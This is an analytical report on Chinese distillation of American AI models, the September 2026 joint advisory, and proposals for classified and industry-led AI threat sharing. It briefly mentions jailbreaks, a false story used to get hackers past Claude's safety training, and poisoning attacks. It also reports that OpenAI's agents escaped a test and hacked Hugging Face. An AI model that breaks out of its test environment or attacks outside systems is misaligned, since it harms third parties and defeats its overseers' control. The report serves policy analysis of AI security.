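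By July they were less restrained. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) quotes the post. Kratsios did not disclose whether the information came from Anthropic, intelligence agencies or both. The same day, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

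### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A on 8 September, four and a half months after NSTM-4 and nearly seven months after OpenAI's memo. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also judged that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering or paying for them.

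Their account of how the requests travel is more complete than anything the developers had published. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company needs a middleman. It can go through a "transfer station", a grey-market service that passes requests on and hides the country they came from. The requests then reach the American model by one of several routes:

- the developer's own API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model
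- a cloud company that hosts the model
- an aggregator, which sells access to many developers' models through one account and automatically obscures details about the user.

If a developer blocks one route, the distillers' software switches to another. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that choose a route based on which services are available and how much of each quota is left. The Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription has a flat price, so a team that uses it to its limit pays far less per answer than a customer who pays per request.

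Some of this detail suggests that the agencies had sources beyond the developers' reports. The distillers check the quality of the answers they receive for signs of tampering by the developer. An American developer would struggle to detect this from its own logs because the checking happens on the distillers' machines. But Anthropic could plausibly have supplied the story that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, since those prompts went to Claude. The agencies do not identify their sources for either point.

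The advisory also combines evidence from several developers. Anthropic had described attacks on Claude, and Google had described attacks on Gemini. The agencies list which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each Chinese firm used and for what purpose. No single American developer could have compiled these lists from its own records. The agencies also name three firms missing from Anthropic's February account. StepFun, for example, used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model.

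#### The three recommendations

The agencies want developers to watch for odd accounts and behaviour, such as new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start, subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. Developers can act on this advice immediately, without knowing who is behind an account. It would also flag some honest customers who use the service heavily, so a developer would want other evidence before closing an account.

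They also suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. But a customer whom the developer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and might never know. Anthropic had already said in February that it was working on countermeasures that would not degrade its service to legitimate customers. The distillers also check the quality of their data, so they may notice a change big enough to spoil it for training.

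The remaining recommendation is that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare what they see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been doing some of this since April. Adding the aggregators would help most, since they sit between the distiller and the developer and may have details the developer never receives. But they earn money from the traffic, so they have little reason to examine it closely.

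### The dates in the DeepSeek entry

Readers can check one part of the advisory against public release dates. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, then updated both. The table compares the release dates of most of the American models with those of the next versions of V3 or R1 that could have used them.

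| American model | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
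| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The two entries missing from the table are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which came out in April 2025.

The sentence cannot be right as written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were out by then only if mid-2025 includes August. Most of the listed models also came out after the original R1, the release that caused the alarm. Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the updated R1 of May 2025.

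Most of the claim could be true if it covers later versions of V3. DeepSeek kept the V3 name until the end of 2025, and V3.2 could have drawn on every model in the list. The agencies most likely merged evidence from several versions and gave the wrong end date. The entry on MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the sources for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December, so this claim could also be true if "M2" includes later versions.

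These two errors are in the part of the entries that readers can check. Readers have to take nearly everything else on trust, so the errors are a reason for some caution about the rest. They do not show that the distillation never happened. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic had accused both companies, each relying on its own logs.

Outsiders can also check the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The criticism is fair when aimed at people who quoted the number as the whole cost of the model, but less so when aimed at DeepSeek.

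Outsiders cannot confirm who held the accounts, how many tokens each company took or what Chinese officials knew. The four American developers can check the parts that concern their own models. But if the agencies got those parts from the developers, the developers' agreement would not be independent confirmation.

The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development is the hardest to test. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies found distillation valuable. To say how much of each model's ability came from copying, the agencies would need to know what else went into it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a Z.AI model, expresses doubt that copying explains the progress of Chinese developers. Z.AI credits its results to more training tasks and more computing power for reinforcement learning, and a company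 cannot simply copy the systems that run this training from another model's answers. The article also asks why American developers turned to the government for help instead of blocking the practice faster.

### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government had already answered the July accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), issued on 27 July. The ministry dismissed the charges as lacking "any actual evidence" and called them a double standard. It argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies, and that some Chinese models already lead the world. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

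The argument from speed is weak if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, because a company that can redirect its traffic within a day can start copying a new model almost as soon as it appears. The complaint about double standards is stronger. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that artists, authors and publishers are suing American developers for training on copyrighted work. On distillation itself, however, DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid distillation of their models and try to block it. The ministry's point about evidence was reasonable in July, when the public case against Moonshot's K3 was little more than a post on X.

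A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai focuses more on how American politicians use the issue. It describes an April Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing" as extending an old story about Chinese theft of intellectual property to distillation, alongside bills that would tighten controls on the spread of AI. This criticism does not rebut the developers' evidence, since politicians can exploit a true accusation, but it is a reason to keep the technical findings separate from the case for sanctions.

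In Senate testimony, Helen Toner of CSET described distillation as one threat among several. Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the model itself rather than an imitation of some of its abilities. Distillation is also easier for developers to spot than an insider, who may leave no trace in their logs, because it generates millions of requests. The information that the government and developers have managed to share is therefore about the threat developers can best see for themselves.

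### The speed of the warnings, and the decision to publish

The public record shows how long it took to publish warnings, but companies and agencies may have shared them sooner. Anthropic was passing indicators to other companies and the authorities by February, and agencies may have briefed developers privately after April. Neither the government nor the developers have published the date of any such briefing.

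The copying continued anyway. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, and the agencies say Moonshot later extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for the model it released in July. By the middle of the year, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released after the February disclosures. The campaigns might have been larger without the warnings, but knowing who was responsible was not enough to stop them.

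Publishing the September advisory let the agencies reach audiences that would never have received a private briefing, such as small developers, aggregators and foreign governments. Two days later, WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) relayed it to American water utilities. Distillation poses little threat to those utilities, but they had an ISAC to pass the warning on, while AI developers, the intended audience, did not yet have one.

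Because the agencies published the warning widely, DeepSeek and the other distillers could also read which of their sources the Americans had identified and which account behaviour would attract attention. A distiller can respond by starting new accounts slowly and keeping each one below its limit, though it would then need more accounts to collect the same number of answers. The agencies had less reason to publish the advice to alter answers in secret, since only a handful of developers could use it. They could have sent it to those developers privately, without reminding the Chinese companies to check their data.

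## The case for a permanent classified channel

Because the September advisory was public, the agencies had to leave out anything they did not want a Chinese company to know. Supporters of a permanent classified channel want officials to tell developers privately what was left out. They also want the people, secure rooms and legal agreements to be in place before a crisis.

The most detailed plan is in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) by Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared staff from intelligence agencies and AI developers would work on the same classified material. Intelligence agencies use "fusion" to mean combining fragments from many sources into one assessment.

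*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes giving a similar job to an existing office. The White House would make ODNI the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks. ODNI would gather classified intelligence, and CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. ODNI would then send the combined information to other agencies and to industry, through separate channels for different levels of secrecy.

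Hersman also cites two research centres in support, but they ask for less. CSET wants agencies to share intelligence with developers, mostly through existing bodies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that AI companies join the AI-ISAC and take part in regular joint exercises. The report deals more with what developers tell the government than with what the government tells them. Sharing more intelligence therefore has broad support, but the proposal for a new institution to handle it is mainly Hersman's.

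### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that governments learn of the most serious threats mainly through secret sources. A foreign biological weapons programme leaves few public traces. A plan to bribe someone at a data centre may exist only in a few people's heads and messages until they carry it out. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) add that countermeasures against dangerous uses of AI may require data only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, police records and readings from government sensors. OpenAI accepts much of this, and its *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the things no private company can replicate.

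The next premise is that developers cannot design safeguards against threats they are not allowed to see. An engineer building the filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons can learn from published research which diseases are most dangerous, and block questions about them. But an intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons programme has been stuck for two years on a routine production step that vaccine makers also perform. Unless the agency tells her, she will probably allow questions about that step, because blocking them would annoy thousands of legitimate users.

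Developers can still take some precautions without intelligence, such as limiting who can copy their model weights. CSET points out that agencies can share what they have learned from running secure buildings and networks, even when the intelligence is too sensitive to share. Intelligence helps most when a developer has to choose between defences, because it indicates which one an attacker is about to test. Egan and colleagues write that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage national security risks, and secret briefings could supply only the expertise.

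The third premise is that arrangements improvised in a crisis fail. Hersman's main evidence is the government's decision in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, including Mythos, for 18 days. She calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went along. One disputed case is weak evidence for a general rule, but the premise is plausible without it, because nobody can vet staff, build a secure room and negotiate a non-disclosure agreement during the week in which a foreign intelligence service is copying a model.

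### How the centre would work

Hersman would give the centre five main tasks:

- passing classified threat reports to companies, and sensitive company reports to agencies, as a daily routine
- writing assessments that combine companies' technical findings with secret intelligence
- testing models with classified data
- judging whether it is safe to release data that has both peaceful and military uses
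- relaying warnings in a crisis.

Model testing of this kind has a precedent. CSET notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. This shows that a developer and a highly secretive agency can work together, even without a fusion centre.

Companies would share patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and their models' answers, findings about what the models can do, and evidence that a foreign state is targeting the companies. They would withhold proprietary information and any logs that identify users.

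This division would be hard to maintain. An agency can use an account's network address or payment card to match it to a foreign military unit, but those details may also identify a user. If a developer removed the address from its report of a suspicious login, the agency could not check the login against its list of the unit's servers. The agency could instead give the list to cleared staff at the developer, who would search the logs and report only the matches. That would protect other users, but the agency would have to trust the developer with the list.

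Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress established in 2004 after separate agencies had failed to combine what they knew about the September 11 hijackers. She wants to copy its legal oversight, its rules for handling information about Americans, its secure facilities, and its ability to bring the NSA's technical staff together with the CIA's analysts.

But the comparison covers only half of her plan. The counterterrorism centre mainly combines what government agencies know, and those agencies already have cleared staff and a common chain of command. AI developers compete with one another, answer to investors and hire from all over the world. Hersman wants companies and government to jointly govern her proposed centre and lend it staff in rotation. The counterterrorism centre's record provides little evidence about whether that would work.

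#### The wall around the centre

Hersman's plan would bar the government, including regulators and police, from using the information companies share to punish them. The centre would also stay out of foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. Without these limits, if a developer found that its model had helped someone work on a dangerous virus, its lawyers might advise it to say nothing.

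ODNI's directive *ICD 406*, which covers intelligence agencies' engagement with outside bodies, gives companies some of this protection. Its definition of engagement excludes asking those bodies, even by implication, to collect information for intelligence purposes. But it also excludes "sensitive industrial relationships", so a secret partnership with a developer might fall outside the directive.

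The wall would also create difficulties. If a company reports a user who seems to be building a biological weapon, someone has to find and arrest that person. Hersman wants a rapid response to such cases, but she does not explain how these reports would get from a centre isolated from law enforcement to the FBI. In her main example, the centre could have given Anthropic and the government a common set of facts in June. But if withdrawing a model counts as a punitive measure, the wall would have stopped officials from using the company's own reports to justify it.

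### A secret report and its tear line

An invented example shows what a classified channel would add to the tear-line texts that agencies can already release. Suppose an agency has a source inside a foreign intelligence service, and in early March it writes this report:

> TOP SECRET. An officer of the service reports that the service has paid a technician who maintains the cooling equipment at a developer's data centre in Ohio. On 19 March, a date known to five people in the service, the technician will attach a small computer to the cooling controls. A forgotten network link connects these controls to the servers that hold the developer's newest model. The device will copy the model weights over six weeks and send them out disguised as maintenance data.

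Below the tear line, the agency writes a version for developers:

> A foreign intelligence service intends to steal model weights from American AI developers by recruiting contractors with access to data centres. Developers should review contractors' access and monitor data leaving building-control systems.

| | With the full report | With the tear-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | The cooling controls in one building | Every data centre the company uses |
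| Whom to check | One technician | Every contractor, perhaps thousands of people |
| When | Before 19 March | Immediately, with no end date |
| What the team can do | Close the link and seize the device | Escort contractors, look for links to the weights, set alarms for large transfers |
| Danger to the source | High, since only five people knew | Low |

The tear-line version is still useful. A diligent team that followed the advice would eventually find the forgotten link, and closing it would stop this theft and perhaps others. But the search could take months, and the theft is two weeks away. A security team that gets several vague warnings a week may also give this one low priority.

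The developer might not get even that much, because American agencies may leave counterintelligence information out of tear-line reports.

### Using the warning without exposing the source

If guards stop the technician on the morning of 19 March, the foreign service will ask which of the five people talked. The source could go to prison or be killed, and the agency would lose whatever he might have reported over the next ten years. If the agency keeps quiet, the developer may lose its model. These losses fall on different organisations, so an agency that decides alone has a reason to put its source first.

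CSET concedes that, for this reason, some intelligence is too sensitive to share. Hersman relies on tear lines and on "time-driven downgrading", lowering a document's classification on a schedule as it becomes less sensitive. Downgrading would help other developers learn from the case a year later, but not the developer in Ohio, which needs the information just when the source is in most danger.

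A permanent centre could help more by letting someone from the company plan the response with the agency. A cleared engineer would see that the company needs to know about the network link, which its staff could have found in a routine audit, but not the technician's name or the date. The company could postpone all contractor visits at all its sites for a week, blame a fire inspection, and close the link meanwhile. The foreign service would see a delay that affected everybody. An intelligence officer writing a tear line alone might never think of this, because he does not know how the company's network is built or what excuses its contractors would believe.

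The agency could not use this method for every warning, because the foreign service may become suspicious if its plans repeatedly fail for innocent-looking reasons.

### Clearances and foreign staff

Only people with clearances could take part in such planning, and Hersman accepts that clearing company staff will remain slow. She also expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens. This would seriously restrict AI developers, because the person who best understands a safeguard may be Canadian or Indian.

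In reply, she proposes limiting access to a core of cleared experts at the centre, with officials briefing a few other people on a single secret when necessary. Several proposals would enlarge the pool of cleared experts. Rosen and Covino, and LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, propose a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government has cleared in advance and can call on in an emergency. NSPM-11 proposes something similar, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. These reserves would bring outside experts into government, but they would do less for a developer that needs a cleared person on its own security team day to day.

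Hiring former officials may be a quicker way to fill that post. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited staff from the intelligence agencies to watch for insider threats. INSA, an intelligence industry association, has called for rules that make it easier to keep a clearance when moving between government and companies.

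A cleared security chief can read a secret report and tell an uncleared engineer to close a certain network link without explaining why. This works well for simple instructions, but less well for the engineer who builds the biological weapons filter, because she has to know what the foreign programme is trying to do before she can decide which questions to block. Hersman's centre would therefore need to clear some of the people who design safeguards, as well as the people who guard buildings.

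Some developers may already be receiving top-secret briefings. In December 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that a new CIA unit was sharing secret intelligence and analysis with leading AI companies. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026), officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the *Post* could not confirm which ones took part or how detailed the material was. The briefings reportedly cover which American technologies Chinese spies are targeting, which a developer's security team would want to know. If the report is right, clearances are a smaller obstacle than they seem, at least for a few people at the largest companies.

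The CIA's briefings also go beyond defence, covering where Chinese AI is advancing or struggling to help American companies stay ahead. TechSpot describes this as a departure from a decades-old policy against passing foreign commercial secrets to American companies. China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" (Stan, 2026, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). Hersman's centre would deal with threats, but companies would have an obvious interest in asking about their rivals too. Its founding rules would need to specify whether officials may answer such questions.

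### Leaks from companies that are themselves targets

An agency also has good reason to worry about what happens to a secret after sharing it with a developer. The companies that most need warnings about foreign spies are also the most likely to have them listening in. Constantin's examples include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic said in a stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to try. A company that cannot be sure of protecting its own model weights may not protect an agency's report any better.

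Hersman proposes keeping the documents out of the companies. Staff would read them at secure facilities and on classified computers that the centre provides, and she rules out wide circulation inside the developers. Companies are also tightening their own security. According to Constantin, OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices.

The government cannot keep information perfectly safe either. Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and ODNI. The CIA's briefings became public because one current and two former officials talked to a newspaper. A fair assessment weighs the extra risk of telling a few more people against the harm of leaving a developer uninformed.

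Even if a developer learns a secret in a secure room, it can reveal the secret by acting on it. If the engineer trains her filter on classified examples, anyone who steals the filter or tests which questions it blocks could work out part of what the agency knows about the foreign programme. Zelikow and colleagues expect that developers may have to train models on such data to create some countermeasures, which would carry the same danger. Hersman wants the centre to check models and filters for ways an enemy could misuse or manipulate them. The engineer could also disguise the important question by blocking a wider range of questions than the intelligence suggests, but more legitimate users would then get refusals.

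### Export-control law

Secrecy rules restrict what the government can tell companies, and export-control law can restrict what companies tell anyone else about their models' dangerous capabilities. US law treats some technical knowledge much like a physical product, and showing it to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the same US office.

A developer might test its model and find that it can supply a missing step in making a nerve agent. The test report would then contain that step. The developer might want to warn a competitor whose model may have the same weakness, but if the competitor's head of chemical safety were a French citizen, sending her the report could be an offence. Hersman writes that companies risk civil penalties and criminal liability when they pass on controlled findings, which makes it safer for them to say nothing.

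The barrier should be lower when an American employee tells an American official, since nothing goes abroad or reaches a foreigner. The barrier matters more when several developers need the same warning, or when the people who can fix the problem are not citizens. A company could describe the weakness without including the dangerous step, much as an agency writes a tear-line version of a classified report. But a competitor may need the exact prompt and answer to test whether its own filter would have caught them.

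Hersman argues that a centre with a clear legal mandate could settle in advance who may receive such findings and in what form. She also wants a safe harbour for companies that follow the rules, and accepts that Congress may have to provide it. The presidential orders of June 2026 did not address this. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the executive order nor NSPM-11 mentions export controls. Her answer to this obstacle therefore still depends on new law as well as the centre.

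### Why Hersman starts with biological threats

Hersman wants the centre to begin with biological threats and add other subjects later. She sees a fair amount of agreement that AI will soon worsen these threats. By 2025, the best models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one large test. Making a weapon takes much more than the knowledge that test measured, but she expects models to keep improving faster than institutions can adapt.

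Hersman's other reason is the shortage of public evidence. Companies see cyberattacks every day and can study them to improve their defences. Biological attacks are very rare, so a developer has almost no cases to learn from and depends more on what agencies know about secret programmes. She also finds no established route for government and industry to share such information.

Biological intelligence also suits a slow, secret channel better than most cyber intelligence does. Intelligence about a foreign laboratory's difficulties with a production step may stay relevant for years, so a developer can wait for an engineer to get clearance. A list of hostile servers may be useless by the following week, and most of the network staff who need it have no clearance.

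For this reason, the argument does not apply to all cyber threats. In the distillation campaigns, American developers found the suspicious accounts themselves and needed to share their findings quickly, so a classified centre would probably have slowed them down. The same is true when criminals or foreign hackers misuse a model, because the developer can see their requests.

The argument is much stronger for the theft of model weights, especially when an insider helps. In the Ohio example, the developer's logs would show nothing unusual before 19 March, and only the agency's source knows about the plan. Hersman describes cyber information sharing as more developed "at least at the unclassified level", but a warning like this one would start out classified.

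But developers may not need a new fusion centre to receive threat intelligence. The NSA already has partnerships with AI developers, and the CIA has reportedly begun its own briefings. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* suggests the simpler step of designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that existing federal programmes for sharing threat intelligence would cover them. Whether a fusion centre would improve on these arrangements depends on what the NSA and CIA now hold back from developers, and why. If they hold back reports because too few company staff have clearances, a centre with its own cleared experts and secure rooms could help. If they do so mainly to protect their sources, the centre would help only if the agencies and developers could find a way to act on a warning without revealing its source.

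## The case for sharing led by industry

Intelligence officers and company staff would jointly govern the exchange in Hersman's fusion centre. Supporters of industry-led sharing want companies to run the exchange, with government as one contributor among several. They argue first that developers hold much of the evidence. Developers had found the fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns and were sharing their findings with each other five months before the agencies published their advisory.

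Supporters of industry-led sharing also expect companies to speak more freely when no regulator is involved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is usually voluntary and continuous, from incident reporting, which is usually a legal duty triggered by a specific event. Suppose an engineer finds that someone almost reached the server holding her company's model weights, and she wants to ask her counterparts at other developers whether they have seen the tool the intruder used. If her question could trigger a duty to report, the company's lawyers may want to read it first, and the answer may come too late. The Forum therefore wants sharing schemes designed so that taking part does not trigger reporting obligations.

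These companies still want substantial help from governments. In August 2026 more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks. They asked governments to coordinate defence across borders, fund protection for essential services that cannot afford it, and impose consequences on attackers (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

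### How an ISAC works

Companies in other industries already run such exchanges. Financial firms have FS-ISAC, and technology companies have the IT-ISAC, which dates from 2000.

ISACs vet companies that apply to join. The IT-ISAC admits only private companies, including some with headquarters abroad, but rejects applicants from certain countries. Its annual dues start at $3,000, and an older *Membership Brochure* lists higher tiers at $8,000 and $25,000. Members in the top tier, such as IBM, Intel and the food company Cargill, make up the board, so the companies that pay most also set the strategy. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* bar financial regulators from its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems.

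Suppose AI developers had an ISAC with the same rules as FS-ISAC, and the engineer in the earlier example reported the 3 a.m. login from a Dutch address:

1. She enters the address, the time and a short description on the members' encrypted platform. She can choose a Traffic Light Protocol label, and if she forgets, the report counts as AMBER.
2. Software confirms that she belongs to a member company, extracts the address and checks it against earlier reports and commercial databases.
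3. An analyst assesses the report and may find that another member reported the same address last week.
4. The ISAC publishes an alert without her company's name, unless she has agreed to include it.
5. The alert goes to set groups of members, chosen by region, membership tier or interest. Members with an automated feed can load the address straight into their security software and search their own logs for it.

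An ISAC can send an AMBER warning to rival developers at the same time, so none needs permission to forward it. FS-ISAC's version of AMBER is stricter than the general one. Recipients may show an alert to their own staff and to contractors who have promised confidentiality, but not to their clients. Companies that leave FS-ISAC remain bound by these limits.

Government's role is limited but useful. FS-ISAC has two liaisons with CISA and two with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These liaisons help bring official reports to its members. FS-ISAC shares a company's information with government only if that company gives explicit permission, and even then it leaves out the company's name.

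### The IT-ISAC's argument against a new centre

When the White House proposed an AI-ISAC in July 2025, the IT-ISAC replied that the government did not need one. The IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, like phishing, which has no ISAC of its own. An ISAC is useful partly because its analysts look at all threats together and tell members which matter most. A hospital attacked with an AI-written email, a stolen password and ordinary malware would gain little from consulting a separate body about the email.

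The IT-ISAC adds that it already has dedicated forums for AI threats, and that ISACs in different industries exchange intelligence through a national council. It argues that agencies with intelligence on AI-driven attacks can share it through these channels today. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, made much the same case to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He expects existing relationships to produce results faster than new institutions would. Both organisations have a stake in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with them for members and money. But events have supported their argument about speed, because the AI-ISAC still has no known launch date while the IT-ISAC is already operating.

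One reply, which Cybersecurity Dive attributes to the government, is that AI security concerns every industry. That is true, but the National Council of ISACs already connects the industries. A better reply is that the IT-ISAC treats AI only as a tool for attackers and does not cover attempts to steal, copy or corrupt AI models. Cargill, for example, has no frontier model, so its security team will never see an attempt to copy the weights of one.

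Some attacks on models also differ from ordinary hacking. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* gives two examples: poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading material in a model's training data, and evasion, where an attacker designs an input that the model will misread. These aren't conventional software flaws, so they don't fit the public catalogue that companies use to track flaws and patches. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and supports the AI-ISAC.

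*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, proposes an AI-ISAC that would connect frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies. It criticises the White House's version for covering the industries that use AI but not the companies that develop it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favours a dedicated body, and expects it to be far more effective than separate projects on incident data, legal clarity and coordinated response.

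AI developers could share information more cheaply by forming a special interest group within the IT-ISAC, which would give them analysts, a secure platform and a legal agreement from the first day. Makers of voting machines, who also faced specialised threats, already exchange information in such a group, which is closed to government. The largest AI developers have chosen to build their own channel instead.

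### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share security information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers.

| Kind of information | The Forum's examples | A case it could cover |
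|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned data | The false story that got the GTG-1002 hackers past Claude's safety training |
| Threats of unauthorised access or manipulation | Attackers, their methods, technical indicators | Payment cards and addresses behind a distillation campaign |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, autonomous action | A test in which a model supplied a missing step in making a nerve agent |

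The members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, including detecting attacks, testing models and fixing weaknesses. If OpenAI tells Google about a prompt that defeats its safeguards, Google may check whether the prompt also works on Gemini, but it may not use the information to win over OpenAI's customers. The Forum kept the agreement narrow so that the specialists who build the defences would get information they can act on. A wider exchange could overwhelm them with reports that have no clear relevance to their work.

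The Forum has published some information about how members use the agreement. While preparing the agreement, it arranged trial briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They had also used the channel to write guidance and build test sets for prompts about biology and hacking whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. The exchange on Chinese distillation that Bloomberg reported in April also went through the Forum.

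This shows that the channel works in some sense, but not how well. The Forum has not published the number of reports, so members might exchange warnings every day or only a few times a year. Nor has it described an attack that a shared warning stopped. Most of the Forum's examples concern weaknesses in the models, and the distillation exchange is the only publicly known case that clearly concerns foreign actors.

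The Forum's membership is a more obvious limit. As Just Security points out, it includes no startups or smaller companies, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member. Even if all six members learned to recognise a reseller's accounts, the reseller could still send its questions to SpaceXAI's Grok. The Forum planned in February to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still exploring how to share with government.

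### Cairncross on collaboration and regulation

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross supports industry-led sharing. In a talk on 1 October 2026, reported in *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026), he argued that the United States can balance security against innovation only by working closely with industry, and that companies were getting better at coordinating with government and with one another. He opposed regulation because, he said, officials who enter a field directly tend to start wanting to "adjust the dials", a habit that is hard to reverse. He thought this would slow American companies down while Chinese companies, helped by distillation, were following fast.

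Cairncross also believes that companies improve without being forced to. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. He said that engineering work on detecting such behaviour had since grown by an order of magnitude, though Starks quotes no figures.

His argument is most convincing where a company's interests match the country's. A developer loses customers if a Chinese rival copies its model, so it has good reason to look for distillers and warn others about them. It has less reason to spend money on preventing harm to somebody else, as in July, when the victim was Hugging Face.

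In June, President Trump's government made Anthropic withdraw two models, even though he rejects new AI regulation. This complicates Cairncross's warning about dials, because a government can evidently adjust them without AI regulations. Cairncross may well be right about how officials behave.

### Six rivals and thousands of banks

FS-ISAC has thousands of members, which makes its promise of anonymity easier to keep. Readers of an alert about a break-in at an unnamed bank have little chance of guessing which bank it was. The Forum has six members, and each one reading an alert can rule itself out as the sender. An alert about an attack on a coding tool may leave only two or three candidates. A developer that reports a break-in might reasonably fear that a competitor's sales team would hear about it.

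Developers also reveal more than banks do when they share. A bank can pass on the address of a phishing site without disclosing anything about its loans, but a developer that warns others about the hacking skills of its next model also tells them how good the model is, perhaps months before release. The Forum's limits on use are meant to address this, and they would help in a clear case of abuse. But a researcher who has read about a rival's progress cannot forget it when she plans her own work, and proving that she had used it would be very hard.

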